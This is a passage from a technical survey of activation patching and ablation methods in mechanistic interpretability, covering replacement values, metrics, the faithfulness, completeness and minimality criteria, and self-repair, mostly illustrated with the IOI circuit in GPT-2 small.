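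For a subgraph claim, corrupting everything outside the circuit is a more severe test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit. Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that the three Name Mover Heads are the whole IOI circuit. If she restores their clean outputs in a corrupted run, the model may well go back to "Mary", because those outputs already reflect what the S-Inhibition Heads computed, much as the neuron's did in the Nobel Prize example. If she instead corrupts everything else in a clean run, the Name Mover Heads receive corrupted input from the S-Inhibition Heads, and the claim should fail. Restoring the circuit also lets its clean outputs reach components outside it, as Miller and colleagues note, so information can travel along edges that the claim leaves out.

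Tests of necessity can mislead in both directions. Corrupting a circuit may do little harm if a backup exists outside it, as one does for the Name Mover Heads. A model may also fail because the ablation removed something that every task needs, in which case the failure is weak evidence about how the model performs the task being studied.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the usual reading of a denoising result. If the output shifts towards the clean behaviour, the patched activation was causally sufficient in that context, which is a reasonable inference. An unchanged output is read as showing that the information was somewhere else, but this doesn't follow, because the behaviour may need another component restored at the same time.

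### One component at a time, or several together

Patching several components together can have a different effect from the sum of their individual effects, but researchers often patch components one by one and reason about the circuit as if the effects added up. Zhang and Nanda restored blocks of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately.

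Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain that patching one head at a time doesn't show whether a head's effect would be the same if an earlier head had changed. Suppose replacing the output of a head X changes the logit difference by 0.5. The earlier head keeps its clean value when the researcher patches X, and X recomputes its output when she patches the earlier head. To test whether X's effect stays the same, she needs two more runs with the earlier head changed. One holds X at its clean output, and the other sets X to the replacement. If the logit difference again changes by 0.5 between these runs, replacing X has the same effect whether or not the earlier head has changed.

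Kadu and colleagues ran this test on an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover Head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its size criteria in all eight templates. These results suggest that single-head measurements can be reused for that pair, provided the Name Mover Head's output is held fixed. However, Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

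It may not hold for other pairs. Kadu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case where each component responds linearly to earlier ones, single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of the hypotheses they considered (polynomials up to degree three) with two components, and 71% with five. In 185 runs on three real models, single patches could in principle distinguish all the hypotheses, but in 171 of those runs, patching both components together made the interaction that the connection predicted over ten times more visible, in mean square.

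### What to measure

The logit difference is the usual measure for IOI, but it can mislead in denoising experiments because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name. A patch that only damages the model will lower the logit for "John", which raises the logit difference even if the patch has not restored "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Probability has a different weakness, which is that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Patching the Negative Name Mover Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than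 their cut-off for detection, though the head was easy to detect with the logit difference. Accuracy is cruder still, but Heimersheim and Nanda consider it acceptable for confirming a finished circuit.

A researcher can also compare the whole output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)],

summed over every token t in the vocabulary, where P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to t and Q(t) is the probability after the ablation. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it penalises a circuit for leaving out harmful components as well as helpful ones. It also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the task.

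Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use KL divergence because they want to explain the model's predictions, right or wrong. They imagine a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. A circuit without the noise does the task equally well but doesn't reproduce the model's predictions. Whether that circuit should pass depends on whether the claim is about doing the task or reproducing the model's predictions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that both goals are legitimate and give each its own score.

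The result also depends on whether the researcher averages the loss over all the prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss questions of the form "Which animal is bigger?" mixed with otherwise identical questions that ask which is smaller. Averaging first cancels out a general preference for common words, which is useful if she only cares about knowledge of animals. But it also makes a circuit look accurate when it is too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others. Comparing the circuit with the model on each prompt avoids this.

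### The replacement value

Let A(x) be the output of a component on the prompt x, and let μ be its average over some reference set of prompts. Any output can then be written as

A(x) = μ + d(x),

where d(x) is the deviation on this prompt. Each kind of ablation treats these two parts differently. In the table, x′ is another prompt and ε is random noise.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Constant part, μ | Deviation, d(x) |
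| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Mean | μ | Kept | Deleted |
| Resample | A(x′) = μ + d(x′) | Kept | Swapped for that of another prompt |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε = μ + d(x) + ε | Kept | Obscured by noise |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that does least harm | Replaced by a fitted constant | Deleted |

The reference set determines what counts as constant. If it contains only IOI sentences, a name always comes next, so whatever represents that fact is part of μ and survives mean ablation. If it contains ordinary web text, the same information is part of d(x), and mean ablation deletes it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. A researcher who wants her circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next can use zero ablation. If she only wants to know how the model picks the right name, mean ablation over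 IOI-like sentences suits her better.

With resampling, the researcher also has to choose x′. She can draw it at random from the reference set, or pair each prompt with a corrupted version that differs in one respect. Researchers often call the second method counterfactual ablation, and its results can depend on which word is changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the Name Mover Heads when they changed the second "John", but almost all their methods found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names.

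Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the vectors for the key words at the start of the network, with a standard deviation about three times that of the vectors. This avoids the need to write a corrupted prompt, but it may disrupt more than the relevant information. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, restoring the S-Inhibition Heads fully restored the logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is complete restoration) but restored only 0.49 of it after noise. However, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) points out that adding noise to activations may have no effect on those much larger than the noise.

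### Three toy cases

**A constant that a later component needs.** Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, so μ = 5 and d(x) = 0, and a later component passes on the answer only if it receives more than 3. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, so the later component stops passing on the answer and the behaviour breaks. Mean ablation and resampling both put back 5, so nothing changes. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model needs the component, while the other two correctly show that the component carries no information about the prompt.

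This ambiguity affects recent work on much larger models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that became active when models were trained to reason, and treated a change in performance after zeroing them as strong causal evidence of their role. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the "reasoning heads" lowered the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one question out of 30. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. The trivia heads may carry information that reasoning requires, or they may just supply a constant that the rest of the model relies on. Mean ablation could help distinguish between these explanations, which zero ablation can't do.

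Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the absolute value. The mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation both insert a 0. Later layers have never received a 0, so the behaviour breaks. Resampling inserts +1 or −1, which have the same absolute value, so the behaviour survives. A researcher who used only mean ablation would wrongly conclude that later layers use information about the prompt from this component.

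The mean is a poor substitute here because the component never produces it. Li and Janson show that the mean is the constant that minimizes squared error if the rest of the network responds linearly to the component. A network that uses only the absolute value of the component's output does not respond linearly to it.

Zero and mean ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that has three modules and normally uses the first two. It was trained with dropout, which switches off modules at random, so it has learned to use the third whenever the second outputs zero. If the second module's mean output is zero, either ablation makes the model use the third module, and performance barely changes. Resampling replaces the second module's output with a plausible but wrong value, so the model doesn't switch to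 the third module and performance drops. Underestimating a component is the more dangerous error for someone checking a circuit, because a circuit that left out the second module would pass the test.

The same circuit can score differently depending on what replaces the activations of components outside it. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the logit difference and an outside component adds 2, for a total of 3. Across the reference set, the outside component adds 2 as often as it subtracts 2, so its mean contribution is 0. Mean ablation therefore leaves only the circuit's 1, and the circuit recovers 1/3, or 33%, of the logit difference. If the researcher instead resamples from a corrupted prompt on which the outside component contributes −2, favoring the wrong answer, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the circuit recovers −33%.

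The gap closes if the score takes account of how the model does with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues use

(circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where "empty" is the logit difference when the experimenter ablates every component. Under mean ablation this is 0 if the circuit's own mean contribution is also 0, and the score is (1 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 33%. If the circuit contributes −1 on the corrupted prompt, the empty value under resampling is −3, and the score is (−1 + 3) / (3 + 3), which is also 33%. The agreement depends on the contributions adding up neatly, which they may not do in a real network.

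### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that an ablation can harm a model by deleting information, and may also harm it by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. If a model relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart, deleting that component's information should leave the model giving each answer a probability of 0.5. But if the experimenter inserts the component's output from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer. The KL divergence is log 2, about 0.69, in the first case and infinite in the second.

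To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant

a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(x; A = a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; A = a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the KL divergence, and E is the average over prompts. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

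No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant, a*. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the expected loss of a random choice is an average of the expected losses of its options, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the toy examples, a* could be any number above 3 for the gate and either +1 or −1 for the component whose sign doesn't matter, and neither ablation would do any harm.

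On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation of the median component was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from random resampling. These three methods delete the same information about the prompt as optimal ablation does, so Li and Janson attribute their extra loss to spoofing. The loss from optimal ablation was 89% of the loss from patching in activations from matched corrupted prompts, which suggests that well-matched prompt pairs avoid much of the spoofing.

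This makes optimal ablation a strict test of whether a component carries information that the model needs. If even the best constant causes a large loss, a poor choice of replacement can't be the reason. Optimal ablation is a more lenient test of whether a circuit is sufficient, because the experimenter fits a constant for each component with ablated edges. In GPT-2 small, this can mean adjusting around 100,000 numbers to help the circuit match the full model. Circuits of 1,000 edges for IOI had 32% lower loss with optimal ablation than with matched prompts, and 62% lower than with mean ablation. Some of that improvement may come from the constants. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants could activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task, though they think this is unlikely when the task is complex.

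### How the advice has changed

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words instead of adding noise, preferring the logit difference to probability, trying swaps of different words, and patching single layers before patching several together. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda added that patching from a corrupted prompt is usually better than zero or mean ablation, because the experimenter can control what differs. They suggested making narrow changes to the prompt while exploring. For confirming a circuit, they advised varying everything that matters under the hypothesis, and then corrupting all the components outside the circuit. They also suggested computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

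Much of this still holds, but later researchers have been less willing to treat any one ablation as correct. Miller and colleagues treated the choice of ablation as part of the claim about a circuit. Mueller and colleagues then built fixed pairs of prompts into their benchmark, so that every submitted circuit is tested with the same corruption. With one common search method, circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.03 when the search used these pairs, 0.29 when it used mean ablation and 0.30 when it used optimal ablation, where 0 is a perfect match to the model and random circuits score 0.75. But the benchmark also used matched pairs for scoring, which, as Mueller and colleagues recognise, favours circuits found in the same way, so these scores don't show that matched pairs find truer circuits.

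## Scoring a circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After choosing an ablation, a researcher still has to decide what result counts as a pass. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the IOI circuit. Faithfulness is meant to rule out circuits that can't do the task, completeness to rule out circuits that omit parts the model also uses, and minimality to rule out circuits that include parts that do nothing.

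All three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference when the researcher keeps the circuit C and ablates every other head. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. They took the means over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, because ordinary IOI sentences all repeat a name and their mean would have preserved that information.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if

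|F(M) − F(C)|

is small, where M is the full model. For the IOI circuit, F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. It does this with 26 heads, each at its own token position, which is 1.1% of all the pairs of head and position. Other ablation methods give different figures for the same heads. The paper's own figures also don't quite agree. A gap of 0.46 puts F(C) at 3.10, but an appendix table lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be 74%.

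Faithfulness tests are much better at detecting that a circuit lacks something indispensable than that it lacks something merely useful. Wang and colleagues found this when they compared their full 26-head circuit with a "naïve" 13-head version, which left out the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads and the three "fuzzy" heads. The naïve circuit's gap was 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

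### Completeness and the circuit with two routes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false positives in interpretability research, gives a small example of a faithful circuit that leaves something out. The input X is either 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, each copy it. The output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals the input. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

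Suppose that half the inputs are 1, and let F be the share of inputs on which the output is correct. To test the claim that {A} is the circuit, a researcher sets B to 0. The output is then A OR 0, which equals A, so it is still correct on every input. F({A}) is therefore 1, the same as for the full model, so {A} is perfectly faithful. {B} is perfectly faithful for the same reason.

Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that for every subset K of the circuit,

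|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small, where C \ K means C with K removed. In other words, the circuit should keep matching the model when the researcher removes the same parts from both. For the claim that {A} is the circuit, she can choose K = {A}. The circuit is then empty and always outputs 0, which is correct half the time. The model still has B and is always correct. The scores are 0.5 and 1, so {A} is incomplete.

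K can also be the empty set, which makes the formula the same as the one for faithfulness. Niels and Iván, who analysed the three criteria during a research training programme in 2023–24, point out that a circuit therefore has to be faithful to be complete. A researcher can't tell from a bad completeness score whether the circuit lacks something or contains something harmful. In one of their examples, removing a component makes an incomplete circuit complete.

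### Looking for the subset that breaks the circuit

A circuit with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million, and testing each one means running both the circuit and the full model over many prompts with that subset removed. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, the number of subsets has 302 digits. In practice researchers test only a few subsets, so they may miss those where the circuit and the model differ most.

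Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads in turn, and built K by greedy search. At each step of the search, they drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one with the largest effect to K.

The random subsets and the classes all gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is badly incomplete by the paper's own criterion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests. Other heads, or the same heads at other positions, must account for a gap that large, but it is hard to tell which from the subsets the greedy search found. One of these, for example, consists of a Negative Name Mover Head, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads.

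The random subsets were a weak test. A random subset of the circuit's 26 heads contains 13 on average, and removing that many probably damages both the circuit and the full model so badly that the gap between them is small. The four subsets that the paper lists from the greedy search contain between four and seven heads. Only 1.4% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer, so ten random draws had an 86% chance of including none that small.

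The greedy search may not have found the worst case. The text describes a search for the largest gap between the circuit and the model, but the pseudocode in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. If the researchers ran the pseudocode as printed, a search that directly maximized the gap might have found a larger one.

Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naïve circuit was incomplete, because the model still performed well without heads that the naïve circuit needed. The larger circuit, with 13 more heads, held up better on these tests. But it was also incomplete, since the greedy search found similarly large gaps between the model's performance and that of each circuit.

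### Minimality

The full model is perfectly faithful and perfectly complete as a circuit for any task, since it always matches itself. Minimality is supposed to rule out such answers. It requires that for every part v of the circuit there is some set K of other parts for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The researcher removes K first and then checks whether also removing v makes a difference.

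The minimality test needs K because parts of a circuit can be redundant. In the OR example, removing either A or B alone from {A, B} changes nothing. But if K = {B}, the circuit without K is {A}, which is always correct. Removing A as well leaves it correct half the time, so A scores 0.5, and by symmetry so does B. The circuit {A, B} therefore passes minimality even though neither part is needed while the other is present.

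For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues usually took K to be the rest of the head's class, and chose it more carefully when that gave a low score. Every head scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Duplicate Token Head 0.1 scored highest, at 37%: removing it after the other two heads in its class lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Backup Name Mover Heads 9.0 and 11.9 scored lowest, with a drop from 0.45 to 0.41.

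These results are weaker evidence than they look. A more thorough search makes a circuit more likely to fail completeness, which has to hold for every K, but more likely to pass minimality, which only has to hold for some K. Each head in the circuit has about 34 million possible sets K, and a researcher who can choose among them can often find one where the head has an effect of 1%. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed Name Mover Head 9.6 after the other two Name Mover Heads, the logit difference rose from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts towards the head's inclusion just as a fall would. Shi and colleagues have since turned minimality into a statistical test.

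Niels and Iván show that a circuit can pass all three criteria and still contain unnecessary components. In their example, a component A does the whole task, two other components always output −1 and +1, and the output is the sum of all three. Ablating only one of the two constants makes the answer wrong, so each of them passes minimality. Ablating both changes nothing, because they cancel. The circuit with all three components is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is A alone. If the researcher had treated the two constants as one component, that component would have failed minimality. The result therefore depends on how finely she divides the network, which has nothing to do with how the network works. Niels and Iván suggest scoring every subset of the circuit instead of each component alone, though this brings back the heavy computation that testing completeness requires.

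Other papers use "minimal" in senses that conflict with this one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it unfaithful, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit is smaller. In the OR example, {A} meets all of these definitions, but {A, B} meets none of them because removing either component leaves a faithful circuit.

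The smallest faithful circuit will therefore be incomplete whenever the model has two routes to the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) makes this point about automated searches, which usually reward a circuit for being both faithful and small. Keeping one edge into an OR gate already gives the maximum faithfulness, so a search that also penalises size tends to drop the others. Which edge survives may be arbitrary, since A and B in the OR example are interchangeable and a size penalty favours neither.

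### Self-repair

In the OR example, B behaves the same way whether or not A is present, but in real models, later components often change their behavior after an ablation. The standard example is the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. After the same ablation, both Negative Name Mover Heads suppressed the correct name less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to promote it.

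Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, since it rewards networks that still work without some of their parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets the later layers recompute. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on its output.

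The difference came from two kinds of change. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as

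(change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found for many of the later heads in several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

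One cause is layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most circuit analyses ignore. A head that promotes the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the residual stream vector. The final normalisation divides by a measure of that length, so everything left in the stream counts for more. This can happen even if no other component responds to the removal. For one head in a small model, the rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of the tokens examined under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Averaged over many layers, it offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication.

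Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes, an effect they call erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts, and they concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

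An ablation tests a component at only one setting, so it can't distinguish a second component that switches on when the first fails from one that was opposing the first all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually instead. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the model's verdict that a statement was true or false. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (a dose λ of +1) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed.

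A backup that switches on should contribute nothing extra until the signal has weakened past some point. A component with a standing response should follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

with γ negative if it opposes the signal. For 68 of the 81, the slope of the line was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

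This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is opposition that existed before the ablation, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 candidates because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the share that fits the line is weak evidence about components in general. Three of the ten IOI heads didn't fit. The intermediate doses test whether the response is smooth, but as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, another smooth curve might have fit as well.

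### When patching and ablation disagree

Self-repair is a common explanation when patching makes a component look important but ablating it does little. The two tests can also disagree when no component compensates for another, as in the OR example. On an input of 1, ablating A has no effect because B is still 1. On an input of 0, patching in A's value from an input of 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. Swapping A and B gives the same results.

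*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this patch to decide between the circuits. The circuit {B} holds A at 0, so it wrongly predicts that patching A will do nothing, and {A} wrongly predicts the same for patching B. Only {A, B} predicts every patch correctly. This works because the example is small enough for us to know what to patch. As the paper notes, finding the interventions that separate redundant pathways in a large network is an open problem.

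Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the same mismatch can occur without an OR gate, when components add up. Suppose a model answers "yes" if the sum of two components' outputs is positive and "no" if it is negative. Each component outputs +1 on one prompt, the donor, and −0.5 on another, the receiver. The researcher intervenes on the receiver.

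| Run | First component | Second component | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | +1 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| Receiver | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Receiver, first component patched from the donor | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Receiver, first component deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Patching either component flips the answer, but deleting either one doesn't. The second component outputs −0.5 in every receiver run, so there is no repair. The results differ because, if a component contributes d on the donor and r on the receiver, patching changes the sum by d − r, while deletion changes it by −r. Here these changes are 1.5 and 0.5, and the answer flips only if the change exceeds 1. Neither quantity limits the other, so a large patching effect doesn't imply a large ablation effect, or the reverse.

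The mismatch arises because patching swaps a value, whereas this type of ablation deletes it. If the researcher instead used resample ablation and drew the replacement from the donor prompt, the ablation would be the same operation as the patch.

Khemais also reports a case in a small transformer trained on a synthetic lookup task. Patching the output of its first MLP block flipped the answer on 85% of pairs and typically moved the score slightly past its value on the donor prompt (a recovery of 1.043, where 1 is full recovery). After Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the model still answered 57% of the receiver prompts correctly. This fits the theory but is a milder case than the one in the table, since the ablation caused many errors. The redundancy described by the theory is also only one possible explanation for the remaining 57%, because later parts of a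 trained network can compensate for an ablation.

### What an ablation with no effect shows

If ablating a head leaves the logit difference unchanged, the rest of the model can produce the same average score without that head's normal output, at least on the prompts tested and with the replacement value used. This refutes a claim that the head is necessary, such as the claim that the model can't do IOI without head 9.9, regardless of whether redundancy or repair preserved the score.

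She can't conclude that the head does nothing in the normal run. It might do the same job as another head, as A does. After the ablation, a later component might have stopped opposing it, or normalisation might have amplified what was left. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking heads by the damage from removing them would place some of the most important ones too low.

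Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery. A researcher only has to decide whether each head belongs in the circuit, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they would still stand out after losing a good part of their measured effect. They add that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair could cause borderline heads to be misclassified. Their reassurance is therefore weakest for circuit studies, because these nearly always use narrow sets of prompts, and on IOI the repair was almost complete.

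The researcher can check some of these possibilities. If the head has a large direct effect but ablating it does little, something downstream is compensating for the loss. A small direct effect is harder to interpret, because the head might work through later heads, or it might be a backup that is idle in the normal run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any measurement of one component at a time in the undamaged model, so the researcher has to damage the model first to tell them apart.

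Gong and colleagues look for backup components by ablating each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once after removing a chosen set of main components, and ranking the candidates by how much their effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, whereas a full completeness test covers every subset of the circuit. In GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57. When the method then ranked the other 141 heads, a randomly chosen Backup Name Mover Head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model.

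To test whether any serious damage would reveal the same heads, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to match the Name Mover Heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method requires the researcher to know which main components to remove, and Wang and colleagues had already identified them for IOI. When Gong and colleagues added the heads the method found to a circuit that lacked the backups, the incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained.

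## When zero, mean and resample ablation disagree about the same circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. To get this score, they mean-ablated whole heads, treated each token position separately, and averaged the logit differences over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the same circuit to see how much the score depended on them.

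### The IOI score under other tests

Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. The published circuit specifies both edges and token positions, so the test that fits it best ablates, at each position, every edge that isn't in the circuit there. On that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This counts against faithfulness just as a low score does, because the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour. It suggests that connections outside the circuit weaken the full model's preference for the right name. Ablating whole heads can hide this because it keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including those outside the hypothesised circuit.

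Miller and colleagues also replaced the means with activations from single prompts containing three unrelated names. Scores were lower, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. Scores also fell when they stopped distinguishing between token positions, even though this kept more of the model intact by leaving the circuit's heads running at every position.

Position had the opposite effect on another circuit, which completes Python docstrings (the comments that describe a function) in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. Keeping each head only at its published position lowered the score sharply, so Miller and colleagues infer that the circuit does significant computation at positions its description leaves out. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resampling. The circuit was originally tested by resampling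 whole heads. It might have seemed less credible if edges had been resampled, and more credible if they had been mean-ablated.

The IOI score depended on some choices that seem too minor to report. Wang and colleagues computed each mean from about seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts. The score was also higher for sentences that name the giver first, such as the one about John and Mary, than for sentences that name the recipient first.

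The order of averaging matters too. Let c be the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and m the full model's. Wang and colleagues computed

mean(c) / mean(m),

but a researcher could equally compute

mean(c / m).

Suppose that m is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and c is 4 and 1.5. The first formula gives 2.75 / 3.25, or 85%. The second averages 67% and 300%, which gives 183%. The circuit's behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the scores differ only because the formulas summarise it differently. The second formula also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

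Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores this high can occur when the full model barely prefers either name. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000% of the logit difference. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Because a circuit can get a good average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well.

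The choice of ablation also affects how the circuit compares with other circuits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares the hand-built IOI circuit with the best circuits found by automated search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% below that of the hand-built one. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges and a loss 84% to 85% lower. The hand-built circuit therefore looks nearly as good as possible for its size under optimal ablation, but poor under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because Wang and colleagues built the circuit from a thorough study of the model and it arguably contains the important parts. But that argument assumes the circuit is roughly right, which is what ablation is meant to test.

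### When the replacement favours an answer

Miller and colleagues found that switching ablation methods had the largest effect on a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B. The circuit helps the model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, and an answer counts as correct if the right sport has the highest logit of the three. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. When they resampled the whole model from prompts about athletes in a different sport, it got none right, because every replacement activation carried information about the wrong sport. It still got none right when they left the circuit intact and resampled the rest, but it did far better when they mean-ablated the rest instead.

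Adjusting for the score of the fully ablated model doesn't help here, because both scores are zero. But accuracy is a crude measure. The circuit might raise the logit of the right sport, though not enough to overtake the wrong one, and accuracy would miss this. Miller and colleagues also point out that the researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to list everything it needs to produce the answer, so a score of zero doesn't refute their proposal.

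Ablation can also push a circuit towards the right answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. In one example, they added "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, just before John gives a drink. Both names then appear twice, so an algorithm that rules out repeated names has none left to choose. They used 200 prompts of each kind and mean-ablated the rest of the model.

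| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Right name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Right name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

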